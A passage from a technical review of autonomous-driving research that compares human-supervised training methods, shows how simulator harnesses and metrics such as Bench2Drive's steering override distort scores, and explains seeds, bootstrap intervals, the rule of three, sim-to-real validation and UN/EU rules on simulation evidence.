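| Human driving throughout | 50,000 | 23 | 0.46 | 97% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 56 | 1.12 | 30% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 49 | 0.98 | 70% |
| PVP | 50,000 | 34 | 0.67 | 80% |
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 32 | 0.64 | 83% |
| Reinforcement learning without a human (SAC) | 1,000,000 | 7,940 | 7.94 | 73% |
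| *Wasif and colleagues* | | | | |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 36 | 0.71 | 4% |
| IWR | 50,000 | 70 | 1.39 | 61% |
| RAIL | 30,000 | 29 | 0.97 | 85% |

Human supervision made training much safer than reinforcement learning without it, with 7 to 12 times fewer collisions per step in the study by Li and colleagues. The evidence about which supervised method is safest is weak, because HG-DAgger had more events than IWR in one study and about half as many in the other, and neither study reports how much these baselines varied between runs. RAIL had the fewest total violations in its study, partly because it trained for fewer steps. It had more violations per step than HG-DAgger, though it produced a far better policy.

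The amount of human driving matters too. In the study by Li and colleagues, the person drove 34,900 of the 50,000 steps under HG-DAgger and 14,800 under H-DSAC. A person who drives most of the time should prevent many collisions, however poor the policy is.

### Correcting takeovers afterwards

Human drivers often take over too late, and they sometimes take over when the policy's plan was fine. A policy that copies these takeovers can learn to react late or to give up a sensible manoeuvre. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to repair 11,162 recorded takeovers from supervised cars in three Chinese cities.

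For each moment in the six seconds before a takeover, their software builds alternative paths. Some start the human's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and others are the policy's own plans or random variations on them. A separate network, which learned from ordinary driving and from the fact that a takeover followed, scores all the paths. If the best one scores higher than the recorded path by a set margin, it becomes the new training target. This happened for about a third of the moments examined.

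The researchers tested the policies on 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers:

| Training | Success, all scenes | Success when another car cuts in |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed policy | 70.9% | 86.9% |
| Copying the recorded takeovers | 75.3% | 84.9% |
| Copying the corrected targets | 81.6% | 92.7% |

Copying the recordings helped overall but slightly lowered success when another car cut in. That drop fits the concern about late reactions, although it is only about five scenes. The corrected targets did better both overall and when another car cut in.

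A policy could score better in these tests by braking more readily, without driving better, because the other vehicles replay their recorded movements and the checks listed for success cover collisions, kerbs and invalid outputs but not progress. Ren and colleagues also report only one result per method, with no spread between training runs. In a further test, success rose from 75.9% to 81.5% when the number of time-shifted corrections went from three to five, which is a large jump for such a small change.

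### What a fair comparison holds equal

When the expert is a person, a fair comparison gives each method the same amount of that person's time, including time spent watching. If takeovers fill a fifth of each drive, a person has to supervise 10,000 steps to provide 2,000 labels. In the UAIL experiments, each data-collection method got equal time with the drivers. Too little human intervention can hurt the policy. In *Learning from Human Driving* (2026), limiting intervention to 1,500 frames clearly lowered performance, possibly to below that of the baseline, an existing model called LMDrive.

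Evaluations should count expert labels separately from interventions. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) counts every expert action that enters the training set, and by that measure DAgger used the most expert data in the paper's MetaDrive test. EnsembleDAgger triggered few interventions in the same test but produced a poor policy, so a low number of interventions doesn't by itself show that a method works well.

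The number of training steps should also match, because longer training without new data accounted for most of the apparent gain in the junction experiment by Gao and colleagues. Every method should start from the same policy, be tested on the same routes, and have several training runs with different seeds. Ren and colleagues met most of these conditions. They gave every method the same starting policy, recordings, trainable parts and training budget, but did not report repeated runs.

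The two older studies meet fewer of them:

| Condition | HG-DAgger study | NoCrash study |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | Probably unequal, because watching the policy doesn't count | Unequal: cloning uses 10 hours, and the new method adds labels for about 15 hours per round |
| Labels in the training set | Equal, except that HG-DAgger had fewer in its last round | Equal for cloning and the new method; plain DAgger's set keeps growing |
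| Training steps | Not stated | Unequal: cloning trains once, the others in several rounds |
| Starting policy | Equal | Equal initial recordings |
| Test routes | Equal | Equal |
| Seeds | Number not stated | Five, but only for the new town in new weather |

The HG-DAgger study therefore supports the claim that labels from takeovers are more useful than the same number of labels from ordinary driving or from plain DAgger. It doesn't show that HG-DAgger makes better use of a person's time, because collecting 2,000 takeover labels takes longer as the policy improves.

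In the NoCrash study, the comparison with cloning does not separate the effect of the selected situations from that of extra training. The comparison with plain DAgger is fairer, because both methods trained over three rounds from the same initial recordings. The new method beat plain DAgger by 9 percentage points across five seeds, which is good evidence that filtering helped in that simulator.

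## How far can a simulated safety result be trusted?

Simulated tests are better at revealing a policy's weaknesses than at showing it is safe. A score depends partly on chance and partly on the harness, the software that feeds the policy its inputs, executes its plans and scores the result. Few studies have compared how a policy drives in simulation with how it drives on real roads.

### When the harness steers

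*Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), a study from BMW and universities in Munich and Vienna, found that Bench2Drive's default controller can override a policy's steering. The controller calculates one steering angle towards a point about 4 metres ahead on the policy's planned path and another towards a target point on the route. It uses the route angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is far off its intended course. This rule was meant to reduce noise on straight roads and help with sudden turns, but in some scenarios it replaced the policy's steering in more than half of all frames.

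Suppose a policy plans to swerve around a stopped car by steering 15 degrees left, while the route's target point lies 2 degrees to the right. The controller picks the smaller angle, and the car drives on towards the obstacle. The same rule can also help a policy. If the planned path drifts towards the kerb, the controller may steer back to the route, which hides the compounding error that a closed-loop test should expose.

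The researchers switched off the override for UniAD and VAD and ran both planners on ten routes. They also tested a baseline that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 18 km/h and steers only towards the route's target point. The table gives driving scores, with success rates in brackets.

| Policy | Default harness | Override off | Override off, route points corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 (30%) | 19.8 (0%) | 26.1 (10%) |
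| VAD | 52.4 (30%) | 52.5 (30%) | 59.3 (30%) |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.6 (20%) | – | – |

Under the default harness, UniAD and VAD appear equally good, and both score only a few points more than a car that would drive straight into a pedestrian. When the harness's override is turned off, UniAD loses almost two thirds of its score, while VAD's score hardly changes. The default scores therefore can't be used to compare the two.

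The last column shows the scores after a second fault was corrected. During data collection, the target point was usually about 5 metres ahead of the car. In the test, it was typically 65 metres ahead for UniAD and 17 metres for VAD, and it advanced in jumps. The turn command comes from the same point on the route, so it can also change too early. A policy may receive "right", begin to turn, and then receive "straight" while it is still in the junction. Restoring the training distance raised both scores by 6 to 7 points.

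Ten routes are very few, and the effect on the full benchmark is probably smaller. With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.6 on all 220 routes. *Driving on Memory* lists an earlier published score of 45.8, so the loss is about 8 points instead of 27, although the two scores come from separate runs. The override also affects only policies that pass their waypoints to the default controller. Of the eight models that Aghajanzadeh and colleagues examined, only UniAD and VAD do this, so the finding doesn't discredit Bench2Drive results in general.

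The benchmark's comfort score mostly measures how long the car stands still. Across the eight models, its correlation with stationary time was 0.97. The software assumed the wrong sampling rate and compared degrees with limits set in radians, so it rated almost all actual driving as uncomfortable. It also awarded points per second, so a stuck car kept gaining them. A corrected score that counts comfort per metre driven had a correlation of 0.06 with stationary time.

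### Good scores without a view of the traffic

A harness can work as intended and still reward a policy for something other than reacting to traffic. To measure this, *Driving on Memory* replaced DrivoR's view of the scene with up to ten stored views from earlier drives, all recorded within 20 metres of the car's position. These show the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but not the current vehicles, pedestrians or traffic lights.

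| Test | With cameras | With memories instead | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM version 1 | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM version 2 (hard two-stage set) | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine, 14 closed-loop scenes | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, 21 tests with inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |

On NAVSIM, the version with memories scored almost as high as the one with cameras. Each NAVSIM plan starts from the human driver's recorded speed and acceleration. If the human was already braking for a red light, a policy with a memory of a crossing ahead can keep braking. The version with memories also drives cautiously, and over four seconds a slower car meets fewer other road users.

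A high NAVSIM score doesn't prove that a policy reacts to traffic, because a policy that cannot detect any current traffic gets nearly the same score. DrivoR may still react to traffic when it has cameras. Memorised test locations probably don't explain the camera version's score, because its score on NAVSIM scenes from Pittsburgh rose from 39.0 to 42.7 when the researchers removed Pittsburgh from its training data.

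Bench2Drive and RealEngine, a simulator of reconstructed scenes, separate the versions much better. When RealEngine adds road users, the version with memories does worse than the one with neither cameras nor memories. This may be because it makes more progress, as it did on NAVSIM, and so reaches more of the road users it can't detect. But 21 tests are too few to be sure.

Even on Bench2Drive, a policy can complete some kinds of scene without seeing the traffic. The camera-free version with memories completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction, including all five in which a car joins a motorway from a slip road. It had learned to slow down there every time. A policy's success on those five routes is therefore weak evidence that it noticed the joining car. A camera-free baseline is an easy way to find such scenes, and including one would make benchmark results easier to interpret.

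### Better at home than away

Five of the models that Gao and colleagues tested on LaWanle's turns have a home benchmark, meaning one that their developers trained them on or report results on. These models passed an average of 64% of the turns on their home benchmark and 36% on the other two.

The gap was largest on AlpaSim, where the weakest of the three models developed there had almost three times the pass rate of the best of the other four. The home advantage is more certain for some models than for others. For WA-JEPA, Alpamayo 1.5 and the researchers' own policy, the difference from each of the other benchmarks was too large to be explained by the choice of scenes. For py123d_garage it was not, and for DrivoR the difference was clear against AlpaSim but not against Odyssey.

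A model can have an advantage on its developers' own benchmark without having trained on the test scenes. At least 46 of Alpamayo 1.5's 57 AlpaSim turns, for example, come from recordings kept out of its training data. Developers may still have chosen the version that scored best on the benchmark, and the policy may suit that benchmark's cameras, routes and controller.

To test the effect of the controller, Gao and colleagues replaced Odyssey's with one similar to AlpaSim's. Odyssey's controller follows the first second of each plan, while the replacement aims at the part between one and two seconds ahead, so it carries out more of each steering correction. Their policy had driven 12 selected turns cleanly with the original controller. With the replacement, it drove only 6 of them cleanly and tended to cut the corner. The replacement fixed 4 of another 14 turns where the car had run wide.

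The halved success on the first group overstates how much worse the replacement controller is, because the researchers had selected those turns for having gone well with the original. Across both groups, the policy drove 12 of 26 turns cleanly with the original and 10 with the replacement. The total hardly changed, but which turns failed depended largely on the controller. The researchers tested the swap on one training run of one policy, so the size of the effect may differ for other runs or policies.

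Software faults and model settings can also make scores differ between laboratories. HUGSIM's path-tracking software stopped each calculation after 0.05 seconds of real time, so a busy computer could change how the simulated car drove. AlpaSim's scoring software measured one distance wrongly. Switching on the part of UniAD's network that reads the car's own motion raised its AlpaSim score from 0.119 to 0.213. A published score is hard to interpret unless the researchers also publish such settings.

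### Seeds and paired comparisons

Training a policy involves random choices, such as the order in which it receives the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and two seeds can produce different policies from the same data. *Lao Siji* reports AlpaSim scores of 0.908, 0.912 and 0.902 for three seeds. From the spread among earlier versions, the researchers calculated that a difference between two training recipes must exceed 0.020 to be distinguished from chance when each has three seeds, or 0.034 when each has one. An improvement from 0.90 to 0.92 with one seed each could therefore be due to chance.

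The limit has to be estimated separately for each method. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.9 points on a 100-point scale for Lao Siji and 4.2 points for VaVAM with RoaD's recovery mode.

The choice of scenes is a separate source of chance. A test with many left turns suits some policies more than others, and a different sample of streets would have given different scores. Comparing two policies scene by scene removes much of this variation. With $A_i$ and $B_i$ as their scores in scene $i$, the average difference is

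$$\bar d=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(A_i-B_i),\qquad \operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of scenes, $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the scores across scenes, and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. If both policies find the same scenes hard, $\rho$ is high and the variance is small. For example, take 433 scenes and standard deviations of 0.3. If the two policies drove unrelated scenes, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 0.04. If they drive the same scenes and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, it falls to about 0.018.

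Researchers often estimate this margin with a bootstrap. A program records the difference for each scene, then draws 433 scenes at random from the list, allowing repeats, so some scenes appear more than once and others not at all. It averages the differences in that sample, then repeats the draw and the averaging thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages form the interval. If the interval excludes zero, the difference is unlikely to be due to the choice of scenes.

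DrivoR's results on HUGSIM show how much it helps to pair results by scene. Its score was 0.316, with an interval from 0.284 to 0.349. Gao and colleagues shortened the plan that the controller received from four seconds to three, which raised the score by 0.037. A new set of scenes might have changed the score that much, but the paired interval for the change was only 0.026 to 0.050, so the gain was real on this benchmark. They then gave DrivoR the camera positions from its training data, and the score fell by 0.032. The final score of 0.322 was close to the original, although both changes had affected the driving.

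A bootstrap over scenes treats the trained policy as fixed, so it can show whether that policy did better, but showing that the training method is better requires repeated training runs with different seeds. The bootstrap also requires the scenes to be independent. Because HUGSIM's turns are clustered in a few places, the researchers resample whole scenes, keeping all the turns in each. The intervals are so wide that they distinguish only 4 of the 21 pairs of models.

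Testing many variants also raises the risk of a false positive. If a team tests 20 changes that have no effect, on average one of the 95% intervals will exclude zero by chance. The remedy is to repeat the promising comparison on scenes that were not used to choose it.

### What zero collisions can show

Suppose a policy drives all 433 scenes of the AlpaSim test without a collision. This doesn't mean that its collision rate is zero. If the true chance of a collision in each scene is $p$, and the scenes are independent, the chance of a clean result over $n$ scenes is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

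$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This shortcut is called the rule of three. For 433 scenes it gives 3/433, or about 0.7% per scene. A policy that collides in one of every 145 scenes would still have about a 5% chance of passing the test without a collision.

No policy in the AlpaSim comparison has come close to a collision-free result. Lao Siji had about 15 front collisions, or 3.5% of the scenes, and a standard 95% interval for that rate, based on a single run, is about 2.1% to 5.6%.

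The limit can be converted to distance by assuming that each 20-second AlpaSim scene covers 200 metres, an average speed of 36 km/h. The 433 scenes then add up to about 87 kilometres, and the rule of three gives a limit of 3/87 collisions per kilometre, or about one every 29 kilometres.

The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses US figures of 190 police-reported crashes and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That crash rate is roughly one per 850,000 kilometres, so the upper limit on the crash rate from a perfect AlpaSim test is about 29,000 times the human rate.

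| Claim at 95% confidence | Distance without such an event | Scenes of 200 metres |
|---|---|---|
| At most one collision per 29 km | 87 km | 433 |
| No more than the human rate of reported crashes | 2.5 million km | 13 million |
| No more than the human rate of deaths | 440 million km | 2.2 billion |

The last row is consistent with Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), who write in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that road tests would need to cover hundreds of millions of kilometres. They add that changing the software can make new evidence necessary.

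The comparison with human drivers is rough. Police reports miss many minor crashes that a simulator can record, and the human figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. NVIDIA also describes the roughly 900 scenes supplied with AlpaSim as focused on rare events, such as complex intersections and vehicles cutting in, so a collision rate measured on them shouldn't be read as a rate for everyday driving. None of these differences comes close to explaining a factor of 29,000.

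Repeating similar scenes doesn't solve the problem. With eight starts for each turn, LaWanle's HUGSIM part has 792 drives. If all were clean, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about 0.4% on the failure rate. But those drives take place in only 21 reconstructed scenes. If success depended entirely on the scene, there would be 21 independent results, and the limit would be about 13%. The actual limit is probably between these two figures.

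A large computer cluster could run 13 million different scenes, but the resulting limit would apply only to collisions in the simulator, which models both the traffic and the car.

### Comparing simulated and real drives

Agreement between two simulated tests can't show that either one predicts how a policy will drive on real roads. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores across eight methods. This result is useful to anyone hoping to replace the slower benchmark with the faster one, but both benchmarks could miss the same real-world failures.

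One direct check is to run the same policy in matching situations in a simulator and on the road. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) compares simulations with logs from vehicle tests using two measures of agreement, but presents its results as preliminary. For AlpaSim, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) examine in *Sim2Val* whether the simulator can make a small number of road tests more informative, rather than whether it can replace them.

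Their method needs two sets of simulated results. The first covers $n$ situations in which the policy has also driven on the road, so each real result $F_i$ has a simulated partner $G_i$. The second covers $k$ further situations that exist only in simulation, with results $G'_j$. The estimate of average performance on the road is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(F_i-\beta G_i)+\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta G'_j$$

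where $\beta$ sets how much weight the simulated results receive. Suppose the measure is the smallest time to collision in each drive. On the road it averages 3.0 seconds, and in simulations of the same situations it averages 3.4. In the additional simulations the average is 3.2. With $\beta=1$, the estimate is 3.0 − 3.4 + 3.2 = 2.8 seconds. The simulator's constant error of 0.4 seconds cancels out, and the additional simulations correct for the fact that the road drives happened to be slightly easier than average.

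With the best choice of $\beta$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the real and simulated results. With 200 paired drives, 1,800 additional simulations and a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls by 73%. The 200 road drives are then as informative as about 740 without simulation. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth only about 218.

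Luo and colleagues tried the method on three problems. In one, they used a driving simulator to help estimate performance on real roads. NVIDIA, where most of the researchers work, says in a developer post that the simulated drives came from AlpaSim and reduced the variance of important real-world measures. On a product page, NVIDIA gives the reduction as up to 83%.

Such a reduction would require a correlation of at least 0.91, because $k/(k+n)$ in the formula is always below 1 and $\rho^2$ must therefore be at least 0.83. That is high, but "up to" implies that it is the best case. The method can also train a function to predict the real result from the simulated one and features of the situation. If the researchers used such a function for that figure, the correlation is between the real results and the function's predictions, not AlpaSim's own scores. NVIDIA also develops AlpaSim, so a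 test by an outside group would add considerable confidence.

A simulator that registered half as much harsh braking as the road drives in every situation would have a correlation of 1 with them and still be wrong by a factor of two. The method corrects such errors only because it includes real drives. The additional simulated situations must also come from the same mix as the road drives. If they are harder, the estimate will be too pessimistic.

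The method works best for quantities that vary from drive to drive, such as braking or distance from other cars. It is of little use for crashes, because a few hundred road drives will probably include none, and without real crashes nobody can measure how well simulated ones predict them. Luo and colleagues treat their method as one part of validation, alongside tests of rare outcomes and known failures.

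Few other studies address this question as directly. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) includes real-world driving, but with a small-scale vehicle, and it examines how well open-loop errors predict closed-loop driving. Giving more weight to errors in uncertain situations raised the correlation between the two by 13% in CARLA. The short HG-DAgger trial used a real car with simulated obstacles.

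Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Only 61 reported more than one kind of measure, such as image quality together with driving behaviour or safety outcomes. Most studies aim to make some part of the simulation more realistic, but Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that this alone doesn't show that a policy which passes in the simulator would also pass on the road.

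### Errors from images, traffic and vehicle physics

A simulator can be wrong in two ways. Lambertenghi and colleagues call it false confidence when simulated driving is easier than real driving and hides a failure, and a false alarm when the simulator produces a failure that wouldn't happen on the road. Correcting one kind of error doesn't necessarily reduce the other.

Rendered images can cause both. They may differ from camera footage in overall appearance, road markings, and the shapes of vehicles and pedestrians. Some of these differences don't affect a policy, so comparing the pictures by eye doesn't show how much they matter. The camera layout can be a larger problem. AlpaSim and Odyssey render fixed sets of cameras, so Gao and colleagues had to construct the views that models trained with other layouts need. On Odyssey, up to 62% of one of UniAD's rear views stayed black. A failure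 under those conditions may have little to do with how UniAD would drive with the camera layout it was trained on.

Replayed traffic most obviously causes false alarms, such as rear-end collisions when the policy brakes early. Gao and colleagues excluded turns with vehicle contacts they judged unrelated to turning, which removed up to a third of a model's AlpaSim turns from the count.

Replaying recorded traffic can also create false confidence. Suppose the human driver edged into a junction and an oncoming car slowed down to let him through. In the replay, that car slows down for the policy too, even if the policy enters more aggressively. Rule-based traffic removes some of these errors but adds others, since cars that always brake in time can prevent a crash when a policy pulls out too soon.

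Errors in vehicle physics are probably small in gentle driving and larger near the limits of tyre grip. In an extreme example, *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used simulation to find the safest places to test a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round, and then measured a real vehicle under matching conditions. The simulated car's peak sideways acceleration was 3.5 to 11 times the real car's, and its body rolled only about a tenth as much.

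The car was performing a stunt under a learned controller, not driving through a town under an imitation-learned policy, so the result can't be used to correct an AlpaSim score. But it is a reason to distrust simulated emergency swerves, where safety may depend on how much grip the tyres have left. A policy could avoid a pedestrian in the simulator with a manoeuvre that would roll or spin a real car.

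Testing in several simulators can help identify such errors. If a policy misses the same kind of turn across simulators with different images, controllers and traffic, the policy is the more likely cause. If it fails in only one, engineers should examine that simulator before retraining the policy. Simulators can share a mistake, so road tests are still necessary.

### What UN and EU rules require

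Regulators accept simulation as evidence, but the manufacturer must show that the simulator is suitable. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, allows simulation especially for scenarios that are difficult to stage on a track or a public road. The manufacturer has to define what the simulator covers, show that it is valid for the scenario in question, and compare its results with physical tests. Simulation can't replace the physical tests that the regulation prescribes.

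The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, contain a more detailed credibility assessment. It covers what the simulation can represent, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the system and conditions under assessment. The manufacturer must choose how to measure the simulation's agreement with the real world, state how accurate the simulation must be, and document the results and the remaining uncertainty.

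The UN has since developed broader rules for automated driving systems. Under the two existing texts, a high AlpaSim or Bench2Drive score would not be enough for approval. Before using such a test, a manufacturer would have to set a limit on acceptable error, then compare the simulated car with the real one, running the same software in the same kinds of situation. If the simulator passed this check for lane keeping, the manufacturer would still need separate evidence for an emergency swerve.
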